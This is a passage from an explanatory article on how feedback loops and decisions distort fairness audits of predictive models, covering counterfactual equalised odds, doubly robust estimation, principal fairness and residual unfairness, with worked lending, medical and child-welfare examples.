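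Altered outcomes belong to the outcome loop. Besides the interest-rate example, Pagan and colleagues describe critically ill patients whom a model predicts will die. If doctors respond by giving only palliative care, such as painkillers, some patients who would have survived with treatment may die, and the model's predictions will look correct in the records. Strictly, the loop closes only when someone uses the outcome again, for example to retrain the model. But an audit can go wrong before then, because the altered outcome is already in the records when anyone first computes an error rate. Of the 27 papers Pagan and colleagues reviewed, they list only three under the outcome loop.

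They also simulated each loop separately on an imaginary online platform that recommends a video. The platform had 1,000 users in two groups, with average interest in the video of 0.7 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It recommended the video to users who, according to its model, were more likely than not to click, and it retrained the model after each round.

In the simulation of the model loop, the model began with no useful information and learned only from users who received the recommendation. Its errors soon disappeared for the keener group but lasted much longer for the other, because few users in that group received the recommendation. Eventually, random noise pushed enough of them over the cutoff for the model to learn about them too.

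In the outcome loop, the model began unbiased, but a recommendation raised the probability of a click by 20% and the absence of one lowered it by 20%. After about 10,000 steps, the model overestimated the keener group's real interest by about 0.2 and underestimated the other group's by the same amount. The error persisted because the model was now predicting the recorded clicks correctly. These are toy simulations, and the sizes of the errors come from invented settings, but they show a difference that matters for lending. Approving a few applicants at random can supply missing repayment records, but more data of the same kind won't show how people would have behaved under a different decision.

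All five loops can operate at once in lending. A high interest rate might push someone into default (outcome loop), which would lower that person's credit score (feature loop) and discourage a friend from applying (sampling loop). Researchers often call these loops together performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term to machine learning for predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict. They describe each model as producing its own distribution of people's features and outcomes. Pagan and colleagues call it an umbrella term because any of the loops can change the distribution. An auditor has to know which loops are operating to know which cells of the confusion matrix are wrong.

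### When treatment works better for one group

Medicine gives the clearest example of how changing an outcome affects error rates. The positive outcome here is the bad event, so a true positive is a patient the model flags who has the event.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 who will have a stroke unless they are treated. In each group, a model flags 160 of these 200, plus 80 of the 800 who would not have a stroke. If nobody acted on these flags, the model would have a true positive rate of 160/200, or 80%, and a false positive rate of 80/800, or 10%, in both groups, so it would satisfy equalised odds.

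Doctors then treat everyone the model flags. The treatment prevents 90% of strokes in group 1 but only 30% in group 2, perhaps because the drug suits one group better or because the other has trouble getting to the pharmacy. Of the 160 flagged patients at risk, 16 in group 1 and 112 in group 2 still have a stroke. The hospital's records now look like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, had a stroke (TP) | 16 | 112 |
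| Flagged, had no stroke (FP) | 224 | 128 |
| Not flagged, had a stroke (FN) | 40 | 40 |
| Not flagged, had no stroke (TN) | 720 | 720 |
| Recorded true positive rate | 16/56 = 28.6% | 112/152 = 73.7% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 224/944 = 23.7% | 128/848 = 15.1% |

In the records, the model appears to miss most strokes in group 1 and to raise more false alarms there. Both results occur because the treatment worked. Of the 224 apparent false alarms in group 1, 80 were patients who were never in danger and 144 were patients whose strokes the doctors prevented. If the treatment had worked perfectly, the recorded true positive rate would have been zero.

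An auditor who took these figures at face value would try to fix the model for group 1, when the problem is that the treatment does little for group 2. The same kind of error can also conceal a bad model. Suppose the model flagged only 73 of the 200 patients at risk in group 2. With the same treatment, about 51 of them would still have a stroke, as would the 127 the model missed, so the recorded true positive rate would be about 29%, the same as group 1's. The hospital would appear to provide equality of opportunity even though the model missed 64% of the patients at risk in group 2 and 20% in group 1.

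Unlike the bank's data, the hospital's data has no blank entries, so the auditor sees no sign of a problem. No one can tell the 144 prevented strokes from the 80 real false alarms by studying the patients' records more closely. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that to know a treatment changed someone's outcome, we would have to see what happened to that person both with and without it.

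Coston and colleagues make the same point with two classrooms. Teachers want to tutor students who are likely to fail an exam, and they have a model that perfectly predicts who will fail without a tutor. Everyone who gets tutoring passes. In the first classroom, the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Coston and colleagues give no numbers, but suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, 20 of each would fail without help, and ten of the at-risk boys get a tutor. The model flagged 20 boys, ten of whom passed, so its recorded false positive rate is 10/90, or 11%, for boys and zero for girls, even though its predictions were correct for both groups.

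In the classroom next door, the tutor works at lunchtime and teachers assign students to the sessions at random, regardless of gender, but the tutoring helps only boys. The recorded false positive rate is again higher for boys. A perfect model can therefore appear unfair if groups have unequal access to help, as in the first classroom, or if they have equal access but the help works better for one group.

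Whether the model in the first classroom satisfies equality of opportunity depends on which outcome is coded as positive. If failing is positive, the true positive rate is 100% for both boys and girls, since the model flagged everyone who went on to fail. If passing is positive, the rate is 80/90, or 89%, for boys and 100% for girls.

Coston and colleagues found signs of the same distortion in real data. They studied more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and built a model to predict how likely a new report was if the agency did not investigate. Compared with the outcomes later recorded, the model's predictions seemed to be off by different amounts for black and white families. The agency had been more likely to investigate calls about black families, and its investigations reduced the risk of another report. When the researchers estimated what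 would have happened to all the families without an investigation, the model's predictions matched those estimates well for both groups. The estimates assume the data include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the risk of another report, which no one can verify.

### Why error rates change in an unchanged population

Mishler and Dalmasso give a general account of these examples. They separate the model's prediction, R, from the decision, D, because loan officers and judges can depart from what a model recommends. They compare the periods before and after people start using the model, and assume that only the decisions change, while the population's features, its predictions and how people would respond to each decision stay the same.

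Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(0) under one decision and Y(1) under the other, and the recorded outcome is the one that goes with the actual decision:

Y = (1 − D) × Y(0) + D × Y(1).

Now take people who are alike in everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, including things missing from the data. Let μ₀ be the proportion of them who would have the event under decision 0, μ₁ the proportion who would have it under decision 1, and π the chance that they get decision 1. Because these people are alike in every way that matters, who gets which decision is effectively random among them. The proportion with a recorded event is therefore

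(1 − π) × μ₀ + π × μ₁.

The recorded event rate for these people is an average of their event rates under the two decisions, μ₀ and μ₁, with weights 1 − π and π, the chances of each decision. A model is introduced to change decisions, so π changes, but the people are the same, so μ₀ and μ₁ don't. The recorded event rate therefore changes with π unless the decision makes no difference to the outcome (μ₀ = μ₁).

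In the stroke example, μ₀ is 1 for a patient at risk, and μ₁ is 0.1 in group 1 and 0.7 in group 2. Before the hospital used the model it treated nobody, so π was 0 and the recorded stroke rate among these patients was 100% in both groups. Once the hospital used the model, π was 1 for the patients it flagged, and their stroke rate was 10% in group 1 and 70% in group 2. If the doctors had acted on only half of the flags, π would have been 0.5 and the rates would have been 55% and 85%. The recorded true positive rates would then have been 68.8% and 77.3%, a gap of less than 9 points rather than 45. Mishler and Dalmasso call it perverse that the more a model influences decisions, the further its measured fairness can drift from what its developers saw in training.

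The error rates follow from the mixture. Let m be the recorded event rate among people with a given set of features. The false positive rate in group a is

E[R × (1 − m) | A = a] / E[1 − m | A = a],

where E stands for the average over the group. The lower part averages everyone's chance of having no recorded event, and the upper part does the same but counts only people whom the model flags. The true positive rate has the same form with m in place of 1 − m. R stays fixed and m moves, so both rates generally move too. If m changes differently in the two groups, a model that satisfied equalised odds in training will violate it in use.

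To illustrate this, Mishler and Dalmasso simulated loan applicants of two sexes in equal numbers, one sex having higher incomes than the other. The outcome is not repayment but whether the applicant becomes a homeowner within some period. This choice avoids the problem of undefined outcomes, since people can buy a home without the loan. The settings were as follows:

| | Low income | High income |
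|---|---|---|
| Share of the richer group | 20% | 80% |
| Share of the poorer group | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of getting the loan before the model | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of owning a home without the loan | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of owning a home with the loan | 81% | 98% |

The last row comes from multiplying the odds of ownership by ten. Each applicant also had a second feature, a random number from a standard normal distribution, unrelated to anything else. Mishler and Dalmasso trained two predictors, each on 10,000 simulated applicants.

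Predictor 1 uses income alone. Under the original lending decisions, 94% of high-income applicants and 45% of low-income applicants become homeowners, so it predicts that high-income applicants will own homes and low-income applicants will not. These rates are the same for both sexes, so a given prediction is equally reliable in each group. Loan officers then become more generous to low-income applicants in the poorer group, as they might under an affirmative action policy. The simulation multiplies those applicants' odds of approval by a factor of 1 to 10,000. Negative predictions are initially correct 55% of the time in both groups. If the officers approve every low-income applicant in the poorer group, the table's settings imply that negative predictions there will be correct only 19% of the time. The predictor then looks inaccurate and unfair because more people in the poorer group own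 homes.

Predictor 2 concerns equalised odds directly. It ignores income and predicts ownership whenever the random number is at least 0.5, which happens for 31% of applicants. Because it is unrelated to anything, its true and false positive rates are both 31% in each group, and it satisfies equalised odds despite being useless. This time loan officers raise approvals for people in the poorer group with a positive prediction, with the same range of odds. If they approve all of them, the true positive rate in the poorer group rises to 35% and the false positive rate falls to 14%, while both rates in the richer group remain at 31%. The positive predictions have become more accurate because the officers acted on them. (Mishler and Dalmasso put the largest rises in approval rates at roughly 60 points for predictor 1 and 32 for predictor 2. Their stated settings would allow 70 and 40.)

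The simulations show that the effect can occur, but they provide little evidence about its usual size. Much of the gap for predictor 2 comes from the officers changing their behaviour towards only one group. If they had approved everyone with a positive prediction in both groups, under the same settings, the true positive rates would have been 35% and 33%, and the false positive rates about 14% in each. Equalised odds would still be slightly violated, because the groups have different incomes and so benefit differently from loans. Large violations occur only when decisions change unequally between groups, as in this simulation and the first classroom, or when the effects of decisions differ greatly between groups, as with the stroke treatment.

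Mishler and Dalmasso assume an unchanged population, which also leaves out most of the other feedback loops. Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish applicants who improve their circumstances from those who only make their applications look better. When applicants improve their circumstances, their features change, but any given set of features still implies the same chance of repayment. When they only make their applications look better, their features change and also predict repayment less well. In Mishler and Dalmasso's case, the features stay the same while the outcomes that follow from them change. A real lender could face all of these, along with missing outcomes for everyone it refuses.

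According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Jin and colleagues have since reached a similar conclusion to Mishler and Dalmasso's and proposed an algorithm for keeping a model fair from one deployment to the next, while Zezulka and Genin have examined when a model stays fair after deployment. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) applies the distinction to deciding how much accuracy to give up for fairness. A compromise that looks efficient on past data can prove inefficient after deployment, because another policy would have reduced the decision-maker's losses, improved fairness, or both, without worsening either.

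Mishler and Dalmasso propose replacing the recorded outcome with a potential outcome, which does not depend on the decisions people happened to receive. Demographic parity does not need this change because its formula contains no outcome. In the stroke example, the model flags 240 of the 1,000 patients in each group whether the treatment prevents every stroke or none. This stability applies to the model's predictions, not to the final decisions. In the simulation with predictor 1, the model predicts ownership for 80% of the richer group and 60% of the poorer group throughout. Loan approvals start at 70% and 60%, but if officers approve every low-income applicant in the poorer group, its approval rate rises to 88%. An auditor who compares approvals, as a bank's regulator might, will therefore see a change that someone who checks only the predictions will miss.

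## Can fairness be defined by what would have happened?

Replacing the recorded outcome with a potential outcome changes one symbol in the definition of equalised odds. Write R for a model's prediction, A for a person's group and Y(base) for the outcome under the baseline decision. The counterfactual true positive rate in group a is

Pr(R = 1 | Y(base) = 1, A = a),

and the counterfactual false positive rate is the same expression with Y(base) = 0. Counterfactual equalised odds, which Coston and colleagues proposed, requires both rates to be the same in each group.

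The full tables for loan applicants in groups A and B already used Y(grant), so their rates are counterfactual. In the stroke example, where the baseline is no treatment, the model's counterfactual rates are 80% and 10% in both groups. The model therefore satisfies counterfactual equalised odds, although the hospital's records make it look unfair.

### Why the rates survive a change in decisions

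A treatment determines which of a patient's potential outcomes occurs, but it doesn't change what those potential outcomes are. The counterfactual rates in the stroke example are therefore the same whether the doctors treat every flagged patient, half of them or none.

The result depends on Mishler and Dalmasso's assumption that only the decisions change, while the people, the predictions and the potential outcomes stay the same. That is a strong assumption in lending. A recession lowers the chance of repayment for people whose applications look the same as last year's. Applicants who learn to game the score change the predictions, and a lender that raises its standard interest rate changes what Y(grant) means.

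The result also covers only the model's predictions, not the decisions people make with them. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, show when fair predictions lead to fair decisions. Decision-makers must rely only on the prediction and on other information that is unrelated to both the prediction and the group among people with the same baseline outcome. A loan officer who also looks at an applicant's postcode probably breaks this condition.

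A model that satisfies ordinary equalised odds will usually violate the counterfactual version. Coston and colleagues prove that it satisfies both only if several differences between the groups happen to cancel out. Mishler and colleagues give an example of a school district that assigns tutors. Without a tutor, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail. The district already gives a tutor to 60% of the minority students who need one and 40% of the majority students who do. A new model flags 80% of the students who go on to fail and 10% of those who go on to pass, in both groups, so it satisfies ordinary equalised odds. These settings imply the following counterfactual true positive rates:

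| Share of students in need whom a tutor saves from failing | Minority students | Majority students |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 59% | 66% |
| All | 38% | 52% |

The rates fall because the records count students who would have failed without their tutors as passes, and the model flags only 10% of passes. They fall further for minority students because more of them had tutors. If the district then gave tutors to exactly the students the model flagged, and tutoring worked at least half the time, minority students in need would be less likely to get a tutor than before.

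### A different idea with a similar name

"Counterfactual fairness", a criterion that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, varies the person's group instead of the decision. In lending, it requires that an applicant would have received the same decision if their race or gender had been different, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) sorts causal definitions of fairness into two families by whether they vary the group or the decision.

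A rule can satisfy counterfactual fairness but violate counterfactual equalised odds, or the reverse. Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, imagine a score between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher in one group but is unrelated to anyone's potential outcomes. A cutoff of 0.4 for everyone selects 84% of the higher-scoring group and 36% of the other, so it violates counterfactual equalised odds. It satisfies counterfactual fairness, because changing only people's group would not change their scores or decisions. Raising the cutoff to 0.8 for the higher-scoring group selects 36% of each group. This satisfies counterfactual equalised odds but violates counterfactual fairness, because someone with a score of 0.6 would get a different decision in the other group.

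Coston and colleagues argue that judging fairness by what would have happened if a person had belonged to a different group can do harm when the decision is whether to help. Suppose a girl is likely to fail an exam because teachers have given her less support than they give boys. She might not need a tutor if she had been a boy all along, but she does need one. It's also unclear what it would mean to change someone's race while keeping that person otherwise the same.

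A paper's title is a poor guide to which kind of counterfactual it uses. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) varies the decision, while *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) varies the patient's group in its proposed criterion, "individual equalized counterfactual odds".

### Three assumptions, tried on a lender

No one observes the baseline outcome of a person who received the other decision. Coston and colleagues make three assumptions to estimate counterfactual error rates from ordinary records.

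The first assumption, consistency, is that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the decision the person received, and that no one's outcome depends on decisions about other people. This is less plausible when lenders charge different interest rates, because "grant" then covers many different decisions. It is also less plausible when borrowers compete. If a bank lends to two cafés on the same street, each loan may make the other harder to repay.

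Another assumption is that the data include every common cause of the decision and the outcome. Statisticians call this exchangeability, ignorability or unconfoundedness. A loan officer who interviews applicants may notice that one is evasive about a debt, refuse the loan and write nothing down. Approved applicants will then be more reliable than refused applicants with identical files. A fully automated lender doesn't have this problem if it keeps every input to its rule and everyone it approves takes the loan, because who gets a loan then depends only on the recorded inputs.

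The remaining assumption, positivity, is that everyone has some chance of the baseline decision, whatever their features. The automated lender violates this assumption. If it refuses everyone with a score below 620, no applicant with a score of 600 gets a loan, so no record shows whether such a person would repay. Lenders who use discretion can make different decisions about people with the same file, but often because of information that isn't in the file. A lender therefore tends to satisfy one of these two assumptions and violate the other, unless it approves some applicants at random, which satisfies both.

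Using a model can also prevent anyone from collecting the data needed to audit it. Once the hospital in the stroke example treats every flagged patient, no one can observe what happens to flagged patients without treatment.

Coston and colleagues suggest removing cases in which the decision was almost certain, reasoning that an agency doesn't need a risk score when it already knows what to do. Mishler and colleagues did this with the Allegheny County hotline calls, dropping the roughly 20% with an estimated chance of investigation above 99%. Their results barely changed when they put those calls back. For a lender, the removed cases would include many of the refused applicants it most needs to know about. Suppose the lender in the running example refuses 200 people in group A outright, 90 of whom would have repaid, and 500 in group B, 200 of whom would have repaid. It considers everyone else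 individually. If an auditor leaves out the outright refusals, the true positive rates are 650/710 (91.5%) in group A and 360/400 (90%) in group B, so the gap shrinks from 21 points to less than two.

### Estimating the counterfactual true positive rate

If the three assumptions hold, approved applicants repay at the same rate as refused applicants with the same file would have. An auditor could predict each refused applicant's chance of repayment from similar borrowers, but any mistake in that prediction would carry over into the error rates. Coston and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator, which adds a correction based on how likely each person was to receive the baseline decision.

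For lending, let D be 1 if the lender approved the applicant and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the applicant repaid. The auditor needs two estimates for each applicant: μ, the chance that someone with this file would repay if approved, and π, the chance that the lender would approve someone with this file. Each applicant then gets the value

φ = μ + (D/π) × (Y − μ).

The first term, μ, is the prediction, which is made for every applicant. In the correction, Y − μ is the prediction's error for an applicant whose outcome the lender saw. D sets the correction to zero for refused applicants, whose Y is missing. Dividing by π makes each approved applicant also represent similar applicants whom the lender refused. If the lender approves a quarter of the applicants with a certain file, each approved applicant represents four.

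The sum of φ over all applicants estimates how many would repay. The sum over the applicants that a model recommends for approval estimates how many of its recommendations would repay. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the counterfactual true positive rate:

sum of (R × φ) / sum of φ.

Take 20 applicants with identical weak files. The lender approves five, of whom three repay and two default, so μ should be 0.6 and π should be 0.25. If all 20 had received loans, we would expect 12 to repay. The table shows what the estimator gives when μ, π or both are wrong:

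| Estimates used | φ for each of the 3 who repaid | φ for each of the 2 who defaulted | φ for each of the 15 refused | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right (μ = 0.6, π = 0.25) | 2.2 | −1.8 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Repayment wrong (μ = 0.8, π = 0.25) | 1.6 | −2.4 | 0.8 | 12 |
| Approval wrong (μ = 0.6, π = 0.5) | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Both wrong (μ = 0.8, π = 0.5) | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 14 |

The sum is correct if either estimate is correct, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust. When both estimates are slightly off, the error in the sum depends roughly on the product of their errors, so it is often much smaller than either one.

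The lender also had 20 applicants with strong files. It approved 15 of them, and 12 of those repaid. At that rate, 16 of the 20 would repay. A new model that recommends only the strong applicants has a counterfactual true positive rate of 16/(16 + 12), or 57%. If the auditor looked only at the lender's existing borrowers, the rate would be 12/(12 + 3), or 80%.

When π is small, one applicant can change the sum a lot. If the lender approves one in 100 applicants with a certain file, a single default among those approved moves the sum by about 100 times μ. The values of φ can also be negative or greater than 1, so, as *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* notes, an estimated error rate can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

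The same formula works when the decision alters the outcome instead of hiding it. In the stroke example, D would be 1 for untreated patients, so the recorded outcomes of treated patients would get no weight. The auditor would be treating those outcomes as missing, and would face the same problem as the lender.

### Testing the estimator

Coston and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 simulated people, for whom both potential outcomes were known. In each of two groups, 40% of people would have a bad outcome without treatment and 4% would with it, but treatment reached 71% of one group and 40% of the other. The researchers trained an ordinary model on everyone's recorded outcomes and a counterfactual model on untreated people only. The ordinary model looked better when judged by recorded outcomes, but the counterfactual model was better when judged by the true outcomes without treatment.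 The doubly robust estimates came closest to the results based on those true outcomes.

They then used the Allegheny County calls, each with over 1,000 recorded features. The ordinary model again looked better when judged against recorded outcomes. The two models looked equally good on calls the agency had not investigated, and the counterfactual model looked better by the doubly robust estimates.

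With real calls, the researchers had no true baseline outcomes, so they checked how well each model's scores predicted whether the agency would later place a child outside the home. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random case that ended in placement than to a random case that did not. Guessing gives 0.50. The counterfactual model scored 0.62 and the ordinary model 0.48. If the agency had investigated the half of calls that the counterfactual model scored highest, it would have covered 73% of the cases that ended in placement, compared with a little over half using the ordinary model.

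An AUROC of 0.62 is modest, and the check assumes that social workers judge risk well, because they decide on placement. The check is good evidence that the ordinary model underrated the risk for families whom the agency had helped, but weaker evidence that the estimated error rates were right. Only the simulation could test those rates directly, and it was designed so that the three assumptions held.

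Coston and colleagues also applied an existing fairness method to the counterfactual model from the simulation, which already had equal counterfactual error rates. The method adjusts scores to equalise error rates measured against recorded outcomes. The rates below use the scores themselves, so the false negative rate is the average of 1 minus the score among people who had the bad outcome.

| | Before: group treated more often | Before: group treated less often | After: group treated more often | After: group treated less often |
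|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary false negative rate | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary false positive rate | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Counterfactual false negative rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual false positive rate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Adjusting the model to close a two-point recorded gap created a six-point counterfactual gap. The adjusted model underrated people in need in both groups, especially in the group that was already getting less treatment. The researchers did not repeat the experiment on the hotline data, where the recorded rates were already similar for black and white families.

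### Adjusting a model to satisfy the criterion

Mishler and colleagues developed a way to equalise the counterfactual rates instead. It adapts the method of Hardt and colleagues, which changes some of a model's predictions at random. It works on models that an agency cannot inspect or retrain.

The method takes a model that labels people high-risk or low-risk, with high-risk as the positive label. It then chooses four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original label, of giving the person a high-risk label in the end. If a group's counterfactual false positive rate is f, its new rate is

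θ₀ × (1 − f) + θ₁ × f,

where θ₀ is the probability for people the model labelled low-risk and θ₁ the probability for those it labelled high-risk. Because this is a linear function of the probabilities, as are the false negative rate and the overall cost of errors, a computer can quickly find the cheapest four that keep both gaps between groups within chosen limits. Setting the limits to zero demands exact counterfactual equalised odds. A zero limit on the false negative gap alone demands counterfactual equality of opportunity.

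Hardt and colleagues treated the error rates as known, whereas Mishler and colleagues estimate them with the doubly robust method. They prove two main guarantees under the three assumptions. As the sample grows, the loss from the adjusted model's errors approaches the lowest possible under the chosen limits, and any violation of those limits shrinks towards zero. If the estimates of outcomes and decisions improve fast enough, four times as much data halves the remaining error. The guarantees apply to large samples, so the adjusted model can still exceed its limits in a small one. Once the agency has used the detailed data to choose the probabilities, it needs only each person's group and original label.

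They tried the method on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, using records for 3,175 black and 2,103 white defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had collected in Broward County, Florida. The baseline decision was release, which they inferred when someone left jail within three days of arrest. They allowed gaps of up to five points:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
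|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual false positive rate, before | 43% | 24% |
| Counterfactual false positive rate, after | 39% | 42% |
| Counterfactual false negative rate, before | 30% | 53% |
| Counterfactual false negative rate, after | 36% | 41% |

The paper also lists the gaps, but it appears to have swapped the two kinds of error. The method relabelled 9% of high-risk black defendants as low-risk and 23% of low-risk white defendants as high-risk. The share of wrong labels rose from 36% to 39%. So most of the improvement in equality came from wrongly labelling more white defendants who would not reoffend as high-risk, and the method chose them at random. The estimates are imprecise, so the remaining gaps could be as large as 10 to 12 points.

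The only other features in the analysis were gender, age, number of prior crimes and whether the charge was a felony. A judge knows far more, so the assumption about common causes is doubtful. Mishler and colleagues therefore decline to draw firm conclusions about COMPAS.

On the Allegheny County calls, the method sometimes produced useless results. It labelled almost no one high-risk when the researchers counted a false positive as more than 1.5 times as bad as a false negative, and everyone high-risk when they counted a false negative as more than twice as bad as a false positive. Both results satisfy counterfactual equalised odds perfectly. The method had few alternatives because it used only a group and a yes-or-no label. Mishler and colleagues say it would be better to build the fairness limits into the training of a new model.

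### Principal fairness

Counterfactual equalised odds uses one potential outcome per person. Imai and Jiang argue that a decision's fairness should depend on how it affects people, which requires both potential outcomes. They sort people into categories by what they would do under each decision. Their criterion, principal fairness, requires the decision rate within each category to be the same in every group.

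Their example is a judge who detains or releases people before trial. The outcome is whether the person commits a new crime, which they allow to happen even in detention. Each group has 500 people:

| Would commit a new crime | Detained in group A | Detained in group B | Detention rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether detained or released | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Only if released | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 | 50% |
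| Only if detained | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| In neither case | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 | 20% |

The judge satisfies principal fairness because the rates in each row match. Counterfactual equalised odds, with release as the baseline, merges the top two rows into "would offend if released". The judge violates this criterion, detaining 190 of the 290 such people in group A (65.5%) and 160 of the 260 in group B (61.5%). Group A has the higher rate because a larger share of these people would offend even in detention, and the judge detains them more often than people who would offend only if released.

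Principal fairness and counterfactual equalised odds agree if everyone would have the same outcome under the decision that isn't the baseline. For example, if the baseline is granting a loan and the outcome is repayment, they agree because no one can repay a loan they didn't get. They can disagree if the outcome is whether an applicant owns a home in five years. Principal fairness then separates people who need the loan to buy a home from people who would buy one anyway, while counterfactual equalised odds groups them together because they would all own a home if granted the loan.

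The extra detail makes principal fairness harder to measure, because no one ever observes both outcomes for the same person. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) proves that in general no one can tell, even with unlimited data, whether a decision-maker satisfies it. Imai and Jiang avoid this problem by assuming that detention never causes a crime, so the third row of the table has no one in it. The sizes of the other rows can then be calculated from the crime rates under each decision. But the assumption is false in their own example. An auditor who made it anyway, and who knew both crime rates exactly, would conclude that the judge detains 28.6% of harmless people in group A and 25% in group B, when the real figure is 20% in both. Imai and Jiang therefore provide a way to recalculate the results for different assumed sizes of the third row.

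### Who chooses the baseline?

Coston and colleagues say most risk assessments have a natural baseline, usually doing nothing. But the choice of baseline can determine whether a judge meets a fairness criterion. In Imai and Jiang's example, among people who would offend if detained, the judge detains 150 of 210 in group A and 100 of 140 in group B, which is 71.4% in both. With offending as the positive outcome, the judge therefore satisfies counterfactual equality of opportunity if the baseline is detention, but violates it if the baseline is release.

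No one can determine from data which baseline is right, because the choice expresses a view about which people deserve equal treatment. The case for a baseline is strongest where the decision-maker's duty is clear. A child welfare agency must investigate when a child is in danger, even if it doubts that an investigation will help, so it makes sense to compare risk without an investigation. Coston and colleagues acknowledge that an agency might instead want to help the people who would benefit most. Baseline risk is then the wrong measure, because some people at high risk will do badly with or without help.

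Potential outcomes can reflect past injustice, just as recorded outcomes can. Imai and Jiang concede this about principal fairness, and it applies equally to counterfactual equalised odds.

Nilforoshan and colleagues object on different grounds. They consider a college with limited places and a set of decision-makers who all want more graduates but differ in how much they value diversity. They prove that for almost every possible population, if an admissions policy satisfies counterfactual equalised odds, all of the decision-makers would prefer some other policy with the same number of places. The efficient policies set one cutoff per group. Equal admission rates among students who would graduate require one relationship between the cutoffs, equal rates among those who would not graduate require another, and the two almost never coincide. The argument depends on both requirements, so it doesn't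 rule out an efficient policy that satisfies equality of opportunity alone. It applies equally to ordinary equalised odds. It also considers only graduates and diversity, so it won't persuade someone who thinks equally able students are owed equal chances even if that means fewer graduates and less diversity.

### What the records cannot confirm

An auditor can partly check positivity by looking for kinds of applicants whom the lender never approves. Coston and colleagues acknowledge that there is no such test for the assumption about common causes. They defend the assumption for the hotline by pointing out that the data capture most of what call screeners use to decide.

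The lender approved five of the 20 applicants with weak files, and three of the five repaid. If the loan officer chose the five for reasons unrelated to repayment, about nine of the 15 refused applicants would have repaid, and the estimate that 12 of the 20 would repay is right. If the officer had interviewed everyone and was a good judge of character, perhaps only three of the 15 would have repaid, and the right number is six. The new model's true positive rate would then be 16/22, or 73%, instead of 57%. The lender's records are the same in both cases, so the doubly robust estimator gives 57% in both. If officers learn more from interviews with one group than with the other, the estimated gap between groups can be wrong in either direction.

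## Can the missing outcomes be estimated from the people who were approved?

A lender usually tests a new scoring model on people whom an older policy approved, and it can adjust the model until the true and false positive rates are the same in each group. This equalizes the rates only among past borrowers, but the lender will use the model on everyone who applies.

Take groups A and B again. The old policy approved 650 of the 800 good payers in group A and 360 of the 600 in group B. Suppose the new model would approve 80% of these people in each group, so it appears to satisfy equality of opportunity. The good payers whom the old policy refused tend to have weaker applications, and the new model would approve only 20% of them:

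| Good payers whom the new model approves | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Among past borrowers | 520 of 650 (80%) | 288 of 360 (80%) |
| Among people the old policy refused | 30 of 150 (20%) | 48 of 240 (20%) |
| Among all applicants | 550 of 800 (68.75%) | 336 of 600 (56%) |

The true positive rate among all applicants is almost 13 points lower in group B. The old policy had refused a larger share of that group's good payers, and the test left them out.

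### Residual unfairness

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call the remaining gap residual unfairness. Each group's true positive rate is lower among all applicants than among past borrowers, by 11.25 points in group A and 24 points in group B. The residual gap is the difference between these drops, 12.75 points, and the group with the larger drop is worse off.

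Kallus and Zhou prove that how the old policy chose people sometimes determines the direction of the gap. Suppose that among good payers, the policy favoured those with low scores in group A and those with high scores in group B. Past borrowers who repaid then tend to score lower than good payers as a whole in group A, and higher in group B. Any model that equalises true positive rates among past borrowers will approve good payers in group B at the same rate as in group A or a lower one. Kallus and Zhou call this pattern "disparate benefit of the doubt".

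A lender that cares about profit will probably prefer high scores in both groups, so the paper also gives a weaker condition. If group B's rate falls further than group A's at every pair of cutoffs within some range, any equalised model with its cutoffs in that range disadvantages group B. In the paper's simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, this condition covered every model with a true positive rate between 58% and 95% among past borrowers. But both conditions compare past borrowers with all good payers, so a lender can't check them from its repayment records alone.

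Cruder prejudice in past decisions can be easier to correct. If a lender had turned away a random half of group B and treated the rest normally, the borrowers in group B would still be typical of the group, and equal rates among borrowers would mean equal rates among applicants. Residual unfairness arises when the old policy relied on other traits, such as income or address.

Which group the models disadvantage can also depend on seemingly minor details of the old policy. Kallus and Zhou took a set of credit card holders with known outcomes, treated them as the whole population, and hid the tenth with the lowest incomes. Over a range of cutoffs, models equalised on the remaining people disadvantaged those below the median age. When Kallus and Zhou instead hid the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the models disadvantaged older people.

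Their main experiment used New York City police records of people whom officers stopped on suspicion of a crime. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon and imagined the police using it to decide whom to search. Innocence was the positive outcome, so a false negative was an innocent person whom the model wrongly targeted. After making the false negative rates equal among the people in the records, they estimated the rates for the city's population:

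| Innocent people wrongly targeted | Equality of opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Every group, among people police stopped | 11% | 14% |
| White, city population | 11% | 15% |
| Black, city population | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic, city population | 15% | 19% |
| Other, city population | 16% | 17% |
| White Hispanic, city population | 20% | 22% |

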